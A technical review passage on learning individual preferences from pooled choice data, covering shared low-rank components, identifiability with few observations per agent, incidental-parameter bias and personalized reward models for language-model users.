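Tran and colleagues avoid the separate estimates by fitting all agents' choices at once. They also place the components in the agents' log odds instead of their rewards. In each situation, every action has log odds relative to a reference action, and the model builds them from components:

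log odds for agent i = loading 1 × component 1 + … + loading k × component k

The analyst can learn the components from the recorded choices without supplying any features. Each component is either a full table of log odds, with an entry for every action in every situation, or a neural network that computes those entries. The analyst fits the loadings and components to make those choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large values of either.

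### Predicting a choice in a situation the agent never faced

Suppose that Ada, Bea and Carl's preferences depend on the weather, and that the analyst knows their exact log odds of taking the train. Carl has never travelled in snow.

| | Dry | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0 (50%) | 1 (73%) | 2 (88%) |
| Bea | 2 (88%) | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) |
| Carl | 1 (73%) | 0 (50%) | not observed |

If two components are enough to describe everyone, we can use Ada's row as one and Bea's as the other. Carl's loadings a and b then have to match his behaviour in dry and rainy weather:

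- Dry: 0a + 2b = 1, so b = 0.5.
- Rain: 1a + 1b = 0, so a = −0.5.

Carl's log odds in snow are therefore 2 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.5 = −1, which is a 27% chance of taking the train. The average of Ada's and Bea's log odds would have given 73%. As the weather gets worse, Ada takes the train more often and Bea takes it less often. Carl's choices on dry and rainy mornings show that he responds to the weather more like Bea, although he takes the train less often than she does.

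We could instead have used half the sum and half the difference of the two rows as components, which would give the same prediction for Carl with different loadings. The data determine only the result of combining loadings and components, so analysts should not interpret a single component as a motive the agents share.

The prediction is less precise than an estimate from the same number of snowy mornings would be. The two equations imply that Carl's log odds in snow are twice his log odds in rain minus his log odds in dry weather, which magnifies any error in the rain and dry-weather estimates. With 50 rainy and 50 dry mornings, the standard error of the prediction is 0.65, even if Ada's and Bea's log odds are known exactly. Watching Carl on 12 snowy mornings would give about the same precision.

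### What the pooled data must cover

The prediction depends on who travelled in snow. If only Ada had, Bea's log odds in snow could be any number z, so Carl's, which would be −1 + z/2, could also be any number. Recording a thousand more commuters with Ada's preferences would not help. The agents who visit a situation must together span the directions in which agents differ. With two components, this requires at least two agents in each situation whose loadings are not proportional.

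Carl's own record must also be varied enough. If it contained only rainy mornings, the analyst would know that a + b = 0 but not the value of a, and so could not work out Carl's log odds in snow, which are 2a.

Tran and colleagues show that their guarantee cannot hold without this kind of coverage. Their full condition is stricter and requires that any error the fitting procedure might plausibly make would change the predicted choices of at least one agent in a situation that agent visits. The weather example has too few agents and situations to meet this condition. Its answer is exact only because we assumed exact log odds.

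The condition can still hold when some agents miss some situations. The preprint's smallest example has two agents, two situations and one component. The first agent visits only one of the situations and is indifferent there, while the second agent is not. The first agent's loading must therefore be zero, so it is also indifferent in the situation it never visits.

### From log odds to rewards

A commuter's choice between train and bus has no later consequences in this example, so the log odds are already differences in reward. In a sequential problem they also reflect where each action leads. In the model that Tran and colleagues use, an agent's probability P(a in s) of taking action a in situation s satisfies

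ln P(a in s) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next situation) − V(s)

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and V is the long-run value of being in a situation. Solving for r requires V, which the analyst doesn't know, and any choice of V gives a reward that explains the behaviour equally well.

Tran and colleagues choose one reward by assuming that the average reward over the actions in each situation is a known number, the same for every agent (zero in their experiments). This assumption determines V, and the reward then follows from the log probabilities by multiplying and adding known constants. An analyst can therefore convert each component into a reward, multiply these rewards by an agent's loadings, and add them up. For 128 agents and four components, this requires solving four planning problems instead of 128.

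The assumption is strong because it implies that no situation is good or bad in itself. Suppose a driver dislikes tunnels. The method would attribute her dislike to the turn that leads into the tunnel. If the city then rerouted that road above ground, the estimated reward would still predict that she avoids the turn.

The researchers also simplify the conversion by applying it directly to the log odds, because an exact calculation would need a separate solution for each agent. This ignores the fact that log probabilities, unlike log odds, don't add up in proportion to the loadings, since the probabilities in each situation must sum to one. For instance, doubling the log odds from 1 to 2 changes the log probability from −0.31 to −0.13. Their theorem covers only the exact calculation, but their main experiments all use the simplified one.

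The exact version was better in five of the 12 settings, the shortcut was better in five, and there was no clear difference in the other two. The shortcut therefore seems harmless in these environments, but that isn't guaranteed elsewhere.

### How the error depends on the number of agents

For N agents with n recorded choices each, S situations and A actions, the theorem says that the total error in the log odds is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

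(1/c₀) × √(k ν ln(2(N + SA)/δ) / (N n))

plus a term that shrinks faster as data accumulate. The total error is the square root of the summed squared errors over all agents, situations and actions. The number c₀ measures coverage: it is close to zero if a large error could go almost unnoticed in the recorded choices, and the bound fails if it is exactly zero. The number ν is larger when most of the data come from a few agents or a few situations.

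The formula is easiest to interpret when every agent visits every situation equally often. Apart from the logarithm, the average squared error of a single log odds is then proportional to:

- (k/n) × (S/N) when there are many more situations than agents
- k/n when there are many more agents than situations

With separate estimation, it would be proportional to S/n. If there are 100 situations and two components, pooling can therefore reduce the squared error to roughly a fiftieth, because each agent has two loadings to learn instead of 100 log odds. Additional agents help only until the components are well known, and after that the agent's own n choices limit the accuracy. (The next section looks at this limit.)

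The bound is useful for how it scales, not for its numerical value. With two actions and log odds between −2 and 2, its leading constant is about 355,000, so it guarantees nothing at realistic sample sizes. In a simulation, the actual error changed with n and S at the predicted rate, but not with the number of components or actions. The bound also covers only the total error, much of which could come from a single unusual agent.

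The theorem also covers agents that move to a new environment. If the coverage condition holds, the loss from acting on the estimated reward there goes to zero as the data grow, even if the agent spends its time in situations that are rare in or missing from its own record. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows the rules of both the old and new environments.

### Experiments with simulated agents

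Tran and colleagues tested the method in three simulated environments. In one, agents collected coloured objects in a grid of four rooms. In another, they drove on a highway and differed in how much they valued speed, safe distances and staying in lane. The third was a recommender system whose users grew tired of topics they had clicked on too often. All rewards came from four hidden features, and the method used four components.

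One experiment tested whether coverage matters separately from the amount of data. In some situations, the researchers deleted observations of the agents who contributed most to one direction of difference, which is like deleting Bea's snowy mornings and keeping Ada's. In comparison situations, they deleted the same number of observations without regard to direction. The more they deleted, the larger the error in the targeted direction, and the extra error relative to the comparison situations was concentrated in that direction. This is good evidence that it matters which agents visit a situation, not just how many observations it has.

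Another experiment measured how well the estimated rewards correlated with the true ones in situations that an agent had never visited but other agents had. These are the results for 128 agents:

| Method | Choices per agent | Highway | Four rooms | Recommender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared components | 500 | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Separate estimation | 500 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Four groups | 500 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
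| Shared components | 100 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Separate estimation | 100 | −0.10 | 0.28 | 0.14 |
| Four groups | 100 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.34 |

With 500 choices per agent, the advantage over separate estimation was largest in the recommender, where users who tire of a topic never reach many of the possible situations. With 100 choices per agent, it was largest on the highway, but it shrank quickly there as data accumulated. In another run with 10,000 choices per agent, separate estimation did almost as well. A correlation of 0.53 in the four rooms is still modest, because it leaves more than 70% of the variation in rewards unexplained.

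Complete pooling, which infers a single reward for everyone, did very badly. In a smaller experiment with five to eight agents, its correlations were 0.04, 0.01 and 0.01 after 100 choices per agent, and only 0.09, 0.15 and 0.00 after 10,000. It covers every situation that anyone visited, but the agents' opposing tastes largely cancel out.

The same experiment varied the number of groups. With 10,000 choices per agent, the best number of groups gave correlations of 0.77, 0.53 and 0.34, compared with 0.84, 0.72 and 0.72 for shared components. On the highway and in the four rooms, the best number was one group per agent, which amounts to not grouping agents at all. The comparison is slightly unfair to Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, because their original method uses known reward features and a model of the environment, and Tran and colleagues had to adapt it to work without either.

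Between 8 and 128 agents, the correlations for shared components changed by less than 0.05 in every environment, presumably because eight agents with varied tastes were already enough to learn four components. In a separate test, the researchers learned the components from some agents, froze them, and estimated only the loadings of new agents. Increasing the number of original agents from 8 to 128 raised the correlation for new agents by about 0.15 with components, but lowered it by about 0.25 with groups. Frozen components thus serve the same purpose as Xu and colleagues' starting point, but leave only four numbers to estimate for each new agent.

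The researchers also changed the recommender to show each user less of their favourite topic, then computed how a user with the estimated reward would behave. For every additional 10% of time that users spent in situations missing from their own records, the rewards from two methods that estimate each user separately lost about 17 percentage points of the best achievable return. The rewards from shared components showed no clear loss. Only the recommender was a suitable test, because ordinary behaviour in the other two environments had already covered what mattered for the reward.

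An analyst has to choose the number of components. Using too few made the estimates gradually worse, while using too many did no visible harm. Accuracy stopped improving at four components in the recommender but kept rising in the other two environments. Even when rewards are built from four features, the log odds may not be built from four components, because the best behaviour does not depend linearly on the reward. One reason to place the components in the log odds is that an analyst can check this assumption against recorded choices, whereas the rewards are never observed.

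These results probably show the method at its best. The researchers gave the agents in the smaller experiments tastes that spanned all four features, which makes good coverage more likely. The choice of agents also seems to matter a great deal. With eight recommender users and 100 choices each, the correlation was 0.74 in the experiment on population size and 0.40 in the experiment on the number of groups. The researchers also put the true rewards into the zero-average form before calculating correlations, so the correlations do not test the zero-average assumption. Most importantly, every agent was simulated. Real commuters may each have a few preferences that nobody else shares. If Carl had a private reason to avoid the bus in snow, neither his own choices on dry and rainy mornings nor any number of other people's choices in snow would reveal it.

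## How few observations per agent are too few, however many agents there are?

An agent's preferences are hard to estimate from a short record, even when the analyst knows exactly what the agents have in common. When all the records are very short, the analyst may also be unable to learn these shared components, such as how widely tastes vary or how much a feature matters to everyone, however many agents there are.

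### One answer from each agent

Suppose half of all commuters have w = 2 and the other half have w = −2. The first half take the train on 88% of mornings and the second half on 12%, so overall they take it half the time. A population of indifferent commuters would do the same. An analyst who sees only one choice per commuter therefore cannot tell the two populations apart, however many commuters there are.

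Two choices per commuter are enough to tell the populations apart. A commuter with w = 2 or w = −2 makes the same choice twice with probability 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%. An indifferent commuter does so 50% of the time. With only 50 commuters, these rates are about four standard errors apart.

Partial pooling fails with only one choice per agent, because the analyst can't estimate the between-agent variance τ². A population in which everyone has w = 0.62 and one in which w has mean 1 and variance 4 both take the train about 65% of the time. But after a single train trip, a commuter's estimated w would be 0.62 in the first population and about 1.9 in the second.

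Varying the fare can help tell the two populations apart, but only if the analyst knows how much people mind paying. If a surcharge lowers everyone's reward from the train by 2, the train share falls to 26% in the divided population and 12% in the indifferent one. But if the surcharge's effect is unknown, a share of 26% could also come from indifferent commuters whose reward falls by only 1.05. Comparisons between language-model answers rarely include anything like a fare with a known effect.

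Shirali and colleagues prove that when comparisons come from people of at least two types and the analyst doesn't know who gave which answer, no method can reliably learn which option has the higher average reward, even from unlimited data. Earlier proofs covered narrower choice models, while this one covers any continuous model. For example, in the earlier population with 30% of commuters at w = 6 and the rest at w = −1, the mean weight is positive, but the train share is the same as if everyone had w = −0.05. An ordinary pooled fit would still produce a ranking, by Borda count.

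### What a second answer adds

Shirali and colleagues also prove that most practical estimation methods, including maximum likelihood, can't recover the variance of rewards from anonymous answers. Their remedy is to collect answers in pairs and record that both came from the same person. The analyst can then estimate two probabilities for a randomly chosen person:

- J₁, the probability of picking option 2 both times
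- J₂, the probability of picking option 2 the first time and option 1 the second

The sum J₁ + J₂ is the overall probability of picking option 2, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of the choice probability across people. Dividing this variance by the squared slope of the logistic curve at the average reward difference gives an estimate of the variance of the rewards.

The conversion treats the logistic curve as a straight line, so it is most accurate when people differ little. If commuters are split between w = 0.5 and w = −0.5, it gives a variance of 0.24, close to the true 0.25. If they are split between w = 2 and w = −2, it gives 2.3 instead of 4.

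The two answers can be to different questions. Shirali and colleagues train a model to predict the joint probability of one person's answers to any two questions, then apply it to a question paired with itself. This avoids asking anyone the same question twice, but relies on the model generalising to pairs that may not be in its training data.

They used the variance to correct direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. In a small simulation with three equally common types of user, ordinary DPO favoured responses in the middle of the range, although average reward was highest near the two ends. The corrected version favoured the ends. A stronger correction than the theory recommends came even closer to the best policy, which is consistent with the formula underestimating large variances.

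Two answers per commuter still don't determine the average reward. Suppose 40% of commuters have w = 3.36 and 60% have w = −1.46. This population gives each pair of answers as often as the population split evenly between 2 and −2, but its mean weight is 0.47 instead of 0. A third answer separates the two populations, because 36.5% of commuters in the first take the train three times in a row, compared with 34.3% in the second.

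In general, n answers per agent to the same question determine the averages of p, p², and so on up to pⁿ, where p is an agent's choice probability. A population with k types has 2k − 1 unknowns (k weights and k − 1 group sizes), so the analyst needs at least 2k − 1 answers per agent, which is three for two types. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) also uses three choice occasions per agent, in a model where types differ in how finely they can tell options apart. The repeated choices let the analyst estimate how agents choose among options they can't rank.

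If the number of types has no limit, no finite number of answers determines the mean weight, because a tiny group with extreme weights can change the mean while hardly affecting the recorded choices.

Knowing each person's type removes this obstacle. Shirali and colleagues show that the average reward is identifiable if one person of every type answers every question. But they also found that when a language model is trained directly on such data with more than three types, any loss function that leads to the right policy must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. With four types who are all indifferent, that would be seven comparisons out of eight. Fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the results uses all the data, but takes more training and storage.

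### What disagreement can mean

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three explanations for a 50:50 split: everyone wavers, half the people firmly prefer each option, or nobody has a preference and the survey forces a choice. One anonymous answer per person can't separate these cases, which call for different responses. A developer might average out the wavering, personalise the product for a divided population, or ask a better question if nobody has a preference.

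Saravanan and colleagues show how to measure the lasting part of the disagreement by comparing how often two people disagree with how often one person gives two different answers. In the divided commuter population, two random commuters disagree 50% of the time, while one commuter makes two different choices 21% of the time. The gap of 29 percentage points comes from lasting differences in taste, and it would be zero if everyone were indifferent.

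Repeated answers alone don't separate wavering from having no preference, because both make a person's answers look random, so the survey also has to let people abstain. In simulations with 512 anonymous answers per question, the method reliably identified all three cases only when it had both repeated answers and an option to abstain. At most 64 people per question answered twice, whereas the mathematical guarantee would require about 9,000 even for a single question. The guarantee is therefore very cautious, but the simulations also favoured the method, because their data came from the model it assumes.

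A more practical concern is that people may remember their first answer, which would violate the method's assumption that a person's two answers are independent given that person's preferences. If 30% of indifferent commuters repeated their first answer from memory, the agreement rate would be 65% instead of 50%. An analyst would then mistake this indifferent population for one split between w = 1.2 and w = −1.2. A longer gap between the two questions would help.

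Three-way comparisons also give linked answers. An and Du describe work by Chidambaram and colleagues, who argue that pairwise comparisons can be insufficient when groups of users with different preferences are mixed, and that three-way or otherwise richer feedback is needed. Suppose half of all commuters rank train above bus above bicycle, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison then splits 50:50, as it would if everyone ranked the options at random. Full rankings reveal the difference, because only two of the six possible orders appear.

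### No more answers than features

People often want a moderate amount of something, such as sugar in coffee, and a reward that always rises with the amount can't represent this. The ideal-point model places each agent's ideal item in the same space as the real items, and the agent prefers whichever item is closer to that ideal. In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) point out that ordinary distance is too simple because it treats all features as equally important and ignores how they interact. For example, someone who likes a certain material in a 50-dollar shoe may want a different one in a 200-dollar shoe.

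Distance depends on a table of numbers, M, that records how much each feature and each pair of features matters. With d features, M contains d(d + 1)/2 separate numbers. If all agents judge similarity in the same way, they share M and differ only in their ideal points, so a few answers from each of many agents seem to be enough to learn M.

A café's coffee shows why this can fail. Suppose a customer's reward for a coffee with s spoons of sugar and t spoons of milk is

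−(s − a)² − m(t − b)²

Her ideal coffee has *a* spoons of sugar and *b* spoons of milk. The number *m* is the same for all customers and measures how much milk matters compared with sugar. To make the problem as easy as possible, suppose customers can report exactly how much better one coffee is than another.

The analyst asks a customer to compare black coffee first with coffee containing one sugar, then with coffee containing one milk. The sugar adds 2a − 1 to her reward, so her first answer reveals a but not m. The milk adds m(2b − 1). If she reports that this is 1, then m = 1 and b = 1 would fit, but so would m = 2 and b = 0.75, or m = 0.5 and b = 1.5. Each additional customer has her own unknown b, so even after a thousand more customers, m could still be any positive number.

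*Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* (Wang, So and Vinayak, 2024) proves that this happens for any number of features. If each agent makes at most d comparisons among items in general position, every possible M fits the answers perfectly, even with exact answers from infinitely many agents. General position means the differences between compared items point in independent directions, except where the comparisons form a closed loop. Almost all finite sets of items satisfy this condition.

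The proof starts by writing out the difference in squared distance from an agent's ideal point u to items x and x′:

(xᵀMx − x′ᵀMx′) + (x − x′)ᵀv, where v = −2Mu

The first part depends only on M and the items, and v contains d numbers that belong to this agent. To reproduce the agent's answers with a wrong table M′, we need a new v that satisfies one linear equation per comparison. If there are at most d comparisons and their directions are independent, such a v always exists, so a change in the agent's ideal point compensates for the error in M′. The same is true of every other agent, because each has its own ideal point.

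K agents who each give n exact answers provide Kn equations for d(d + 1)/2 + Kd unknowns. If n = d, there are d(d + 1)/2 too few equations, however large K is. If n = d + 1, each agent provides one equation more than its own ideal point requires, so d(d + 1)/2 agents can be enough if the questions are well chosen. With ten features, 55 agents who each answer 11 well-chosen questions can provide enough information to determine M and all their ideal points, but the answers of a million agents to ten questions each reveal nothing about M.

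*One for All* (Canal, Mason and colleagues, 2022) had already shown that agents can share the work of learning M. When items have ten features, a single agent would have to answer at least 65 questions, while each member of a large group needs to answer little more than ten. The number of questions per agent still grows with the number of features, so if a neural network describes each item with 1,000 numbers, every agent would have to answer more than 1,000 questions.

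### Asking about a few features at a time

The café can learn m from two answers per customer by asking only about milk. One spoon instead of none adds m(2b − 1) to a customer's reward, and a second spoon adds m(2b − 3). The two answers differ by 2m, whatever her ideal amount of milk. These coffees all lie on a line, so they are not in general position and the theorem doesn't apply.

Wang and colleagues extend this idea to items in low-dimensional subspaces, such as product categories that vary in only a few ways. If a category has r dimensions, r + 1 comparisons per agent can be enough to learn the part of M that applies within it. An agent's ideal point may lie outside the category, but the analyst can replace it with a point inside that always produces the same answers. Different agents can answer questions about different categories, and the analyst then assembles the parts into the full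 M. As with the coverage condition for shared components, the choice of comparisons matters as well as their number.

If every category is a line, two answers per agent are enough, but with d features the analyst needs at least d(d + 1)/2 lines, or 55 for ten features. In the café, the analyst could not learn whether customers who get more milk also want more sugar by asking only about coffees that differ in milk alone or sugar alone. The analyst would also need a third line of coffees in which both amounts change together.

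Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated yes/no answers with logistic noise, using ten-feature items that lay on 80 lines. Two answers per agent gave a good estimate of M, and more answers improved it. The method still worked when items lay slightly off the lines, but it could fail when they were further away. All the items were artificial, so it is unclear how often real products or language-model answers lie on or near lines like these.

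The saving also limits what the analyst learns about each agent. An analyst who asks a customer only two questions, both about milk, learns nothing about how much sugar that customer wants. The analyst learns how customers in general judge similarity, but not what any one of them would most like to drink.

### Does a population distribution get around the limit?

The theorem allows each agent's ideal point to take any value, even one that depends on the questions the agent received. Partial pooling rules this out by assuming that the ideal points are draws from one population, and that assumption can completely change the conclusion.

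Suppose the café asks half of its customers, chosen at random, how much the first spoon of milk adds, and asks the other half about the second spoon. If the average ideal is b̄ spoons, the average answers are m(2b̄ − 1) and m(2b̄ − 3), which again differ by 2m. One exact answer per customer is therefore enough to learn m. The same approach works for the full M, because the average answer to each question depends only on M and the average of v. With ten features, M and the average of v have 65 unknowns in total, which 65 suitably varied questions can determine.

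The analyst doesn't have to assume a particular shape for the distribution, but the two groups must have the same average ideal. Random assignment ensures this, while ordinary records usually don't. Suppose m = 1, but the customers who compare one and two spoons like milkier coffee, with an average ideal half a spoon higher than the other group's. The average answers then differ by 1 instead of 2, and the analyst concludes that m = 0.5. A café that studies past orders would have this problem, because customers choose which coffees to consider.

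Yes/no answers require a further assumption. The share of customers who prefer the milkier coffee depends on m, b̄ and how widely the customers' ideals are spread. If m = 1 and the ideals have a standard deviation of one spoon, an analyst who assumed that everyone had the same ideal would estimate m as about 0.62. The two shares can't determine all three quantities, so the analyst has to either know one of them or ask more varied questions and make assumptions about the shape of the distribution.

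Econometricians face the same choice. Fernández-Val and Weidner (2018) note in *Fixed Effect Estimation of Large T Panel Data Models* that assuming a population distribution can make a model identifiable from short records because it restricts how the agents may differ. This restriction is easy to defend in a survey with randomly assigned questions, but much harder to defend when agents have chosen their own situations.

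### When individual estimates spoil a shared one

Having few observations per agent can also distort the estimate of an identifiable quantity. Suppose each commuter has her own weight α for the train in dry weather, and rain adds the same amount β to everyone's weight. The analyst observes each commuter on one dry and one wet morning, then uses maximum likelihood to estimate β together with a separate α for every commuter. Even with thousands of commuters, the estimate of β is almost exactly twice the true value.

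Only commuters who switch between the two choices affect the estimate of β. If a commuter makes the same choice both times, an infinite α fits those choices perfectly, whatever the value of β.

A switcher took the train once in two mornings, so her best-fitting α makes the two predicted train probabilities add up to 1. This requires α = −β/2. Her predicted probability of taking the train is then 1 − q on the dry morning and q on the wet one, where

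q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β/2))

A commuter who switched to the train in the rain therefore contributes q² to the likelihood, and one who switched to the bus contributes (1 − q)². The likelihood is largest when q equals f, the share of switchers who took the train in the rain, so the estimate of β is 2 ln(f/(1 − f)).

Under the true probabilities, a commuter with any α is exp(β) times as likely to take the bus in dry weather and the train in rain as to do the reverse. As the number of commuters grows, f/(1 − f) therefore approaches exp(β), and the estimate approaches 2β. If β = 1, about 73% of switchers take the train in the rain, and the analyst estimates β as 2. In the fitted model, rain multiplies the odds of taking the train by 7.4, while the true figure is 2.7.

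Statisticians call this the incidental-parameters problem, after a 1948 paper by Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott. Arellano and Hahn (2006), in *Understanding Bias in Nonlinear Panel Models*, explain that the error in each individual estimate doesn't shrink as more agents are added, and that it biases the shared estimate. Their simplest example uses repeated measurements with a common variance but a different mean for each person. Each person's estimated mean lies too close to their measurements, so the estimated variance is too small. With two measurements per person, it is half the true value, however many people there are.

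### Removing the individual weights

Conditional likelihood solves the commuter problem without estimating α. The analyst takes only the commuters who used the train exactly once and checks which morning each one rode. The probability that it was the wet morning is exp(β) / (1 + exp(β)), which does not contain α. The resulting estimate of β is ln(f/(1 − f)), which is half the earlier estimate and approaches the true β as more commuters are added.

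The same method works for longer records. The analyst treats each commuter's number of train mornings as given and models only which mornings they were. In the logistic model, α cancels out of the probability of those particular mornings given their number. This method, known as conditional logit, makes no assumption about how α varies across the population or whether it is related to the features.

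Conditional logit discards commuters who never switch. If β = 1, a commuter with α = 1 switches in 32% of such two-morning records, but one with α = 4 switches in only 2.4%. It also doesn't estimate anyone's α, so it can't predict whether a particular commuter will take the train. And it assumes that rain affects everyone equally. If the effect varies, the estimate mostly reflects the commuters who are closest to indifferent.

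Fernández-Val and Weidner add that many other models have no such cancellation. One example is probit, which replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal curve.

### How quickly the error shrinks

Greene (2004), in *The behaviour of the maximum likelihood estimator of limited dependent variable models*, measured the error in simulations. Each data set had 1,000 agents with individual weights and two shared weights, one for a continuous feature and one for a yes/no feature. Both shared weights had a true value of 1. These are the average estimates over 200 data sets when each agent also gets its own estimated weight:

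| Choices per agent | Weight for the continuous feature | Weight for the yes/no feature | Effect of the continuous feature on the choice probability, relative to the true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.02 | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.67 | 1.52 |
| 5 | 1.38 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 8 | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 1.16 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 1.06 | 1.03 |

The error is serious at the number of choices per agent typical of marketing surveys, and still visible at 20. The last column shows that the error is somewhat smaller in predicted probabilities than in the weights. Greene reports that increasing the number of agents from 100 to 1,000 did nothing to remove the error.

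Adding agents can make the conclusions more misleading, because it shrinks the standard error but not the bias. Fernández-Val and Weidner calculate that when the bias is as large as the standard error, a 95% confidence interval contains the true value less than 83% of the time. That percentage falls towards zero as the number of agents grows.

Analysts can estimate the bias and subtract it, but this works better for longer records than for short ones, where the bias is largest. Arellano and Hahn describe corrections that remove the part of the bias proportional to 1/n and leave a part proportional to 1/n². In their variance example, one correction raises the estimate from 90% to 99% of the true value with ten measurements per person, but only from 50% to 75% with two.

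Partial pooling of α is another option, but the usual version assumes that α is unrelated to the features. This would be wrong if, for example, people who like trains move to places with faster trains. Greene tested such a case using probit, with individual weights that were correlated with both features. The true shared weights were again 1:

| Method | Continuous feature, 3 choices | Yes/no feature, 3 choices | Continuous feature, 8 choices | Yes/no feature, 8 choices |
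|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate individual weights | 1.87 | 1.77 | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| Partial pooling | 0.42 | 2.63 | 0.25 | 2.29 |
| Complete pooling | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Partial pooling was clearly the worst method here, even with eight choices per agent. With three choices per agent, complete pooling came closest to the true values, although it ignored individual differences.

This is a harsh test, because Greene designed the simulation to break the assumption that partial pooling relies on. An analyst could have avoided much of the damage by letting the population mean of α depend on each agent's average feature values, as Greene did when generating the individual weights. Still, the results show that a population distribution can make short records usable only if it correctly describes how the agents' weights relate to the situations they face.

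The minimum record length therefore depends on what the analyst wants to learn and is willing to assume:

| Observations per agent | What enough agents can then determine | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 choice between the same two options | The overall share choosing each option | The agents are a random sample |
| 1 exact answer about varied items | The shared measure of similarity, M | The questions are unrelated to the agents' ideal points |
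| 2 answers to the same question | How much choice probabilities vary across agents | An agent's answers are independent, given its preferences |
| 2 choices in different conditions | A shared weight, such as the effect of rain, but no individual weights | Logistic choice, and the same effect for everyone |
| 2k − 1 answers to the same question | The weights and sizes of k types | There are at most k types, and an agent's answers are independent, given its type |
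| r + 1 exact answers | The part of M that applies within an r-dimensional category | The items lie in that category and vary enough within it |
| d + 1 exact answers | All of M and every agent's ideal point | All agents share M, and the questions are well chosen |

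## Does pooling help reward models learn individual language-model users?

A reward model fitted to people's comparisons of answers can score millions more that nobody has read. Developers use the scores to train the language model or to help pick the best of several answers to the same question. A personal reward model scores answers for one user at a time.

Pooling helps reward models learn individual users' preferences, but mainly by teaching the models what users have in common. In experiments with real people, personalizing the model to each user has usually raised accuracy by three percentage points or less over a single pooled model, and in the most direct test it did not raise accuracy at all. Gains are often much larger for simulated users, largely because of how researchers build those users.

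### How much data does each user provide?

Users have to read two answers to supply one comparison, so most supply very few. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Adapts to Any* that a product also keeps gaining new users, whose choices nobody could have collected in advance.

Most of the evidence from real people comes from four data sets that record who made each choice. PRISM contains feedback from 1,500 participants in 75 countries on value-laden questions, and Community Alignment covers 15,000 participants in five countries. The other two are Reddit TL;DR, in which annotators choose between two summaries of a post, and the votes from Chatbot Arena. Researchers usually drop the least active people before fitting personal models:

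| Data set | Users kept | Data per user kept |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,287 with at least 6 conversations | About 6 conversations |
| Reddit TL;DR | 40 with at least 50 comparisons | About 3,750 comparisons |
| Chatbot Arena | 38 with at least 25 training comparisons | 25 or 12 comparisons for training, about 15 for testing |
| Community Alignment | 200, sampled from those with at least 50 comparisons in English | Median of 225 comparisons |

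The PRISM and Reddit TL;DR figures come from Cai and colleagues, the Chatbot Arena figures from *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), and the Community Alignment figures from *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026).

Only 941 of Community Alignment's 15,000 participants left 100 or more usable comparisons in English, so filtering at that threshold removes almost everyone, and people that active may not be typical. Reddit TL;DR's annotators made thousands of choices each, so researchers keep only 100 or 150 per person for training to imitate ordinary users. PRISM is probably the closest to everyday use, with an average of 5.7 conversations per person, according to Lee and colleagues.

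### What do the methods share between users?

Most of these methods start from a pretrained reward model, which turns a prompt x and an answer y into a list of numerical features, e(x, y). In several of the studies, the list has 4,096 features. A few dozen comparisons from one user alone are far too few to estimate a weight for each feature.

LoRe, short for low-rank reward modeling, uses the shared components described earlier. User u's reward for an answer is

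r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u

Each of the K columns of the table V is one component, and w_u contains the user's K loadings. With eight components, describing a new user takes eight numbers instead of 4,096. Suppose there are two components, and one answer beats another by 2 points on the first but loses by 1 point on the second. For a user with loadings of 0.8 and 0.2, that answer has a reward advantage of 1.4, and the user picks it 80% of the time. For a user with loadings of 0.2 and 0.8, its advantage is −0.4, and the user picks it 40% of the time.

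LoRe requires the loadings to be zero or more and to add up to one, so no user can dislike what a component rewards. Eldagla and colleagues remove this restriction and split the loadings into a population effect and a user effect:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

The method penalises large user effects, which makes it a form of partial pooling. The penalty applies to Vδ_u, the resulting change in the reward weights, so it doesn't depend on how the components are scaled. Setting every δ_u to zero turns the fitted model into a single reward for everyone, and the resulting drop in accuracy measures how much the user effects contributed.

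Cai and colleagues' method, Meta Reward Modeling, applies the earlier idea of a quickly adapting starting point to the loadings, and learns the components at the same time. It uses 10% of each training user's comparisons for the trial step and the other 90% to check the result. It also gives more weight to users it predicts badly, multiplying each user's loss by a factor that depends on how far the loss is above or below the batch median. A loss 0.5 above the median is multiplied by 0.73, and one 0.5 below by 0.27.

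PAL shares a few prototypes (ideal points) across all users and describes each user as a mixture of them. VPL trains a network to turn a user's past choices into a short list of numbers, which the shared reward model receives as an extra input. VPL therefore needs no fitting for a new user, but Lee and colleagues warn that its description of users can collapse and become uninformative when feedback is sparse. Their method describes each user by a distribution that narrows as choices accumulate, and it gives more weight to more informative choices.

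Xu and colleagues' method, PerSPL, keeps LoRe's structure but also trains on answers that nobody has judged. The model predicts whether each user would like each of these answers, and its confident predictions are used as labels for further training. This requires a score cutoff that works across prompts, which comparisons alone do not provide. If the model scores the two answers to one prompt at 101 and 100, and the two answers to another at 1 and 0, both rankings can be right, but no single cutoff separates liked from disliked answers. PerSPL therefore penalises pairs whose average score is far from zero. Centring the scores in this example would turn both pairs into 0.5 and −0.5.

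### Results for real people

Cai and colleagues used half of the people in each data set to learn what users share, and treated the other half as new users who supply a few comparisons later. They held back half of each person's data for testing and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. On Reddit TL;DR, the methods had 100 training comparisons from each person in the first group and 50 from each new user. The table shows how often each method predicted the preferred answer:

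| Method | PRISM, training users | PRISM, new users | Reddit TL;DR, training users | Reddit TL;DR, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained reward model | 59.5% | 59.5% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
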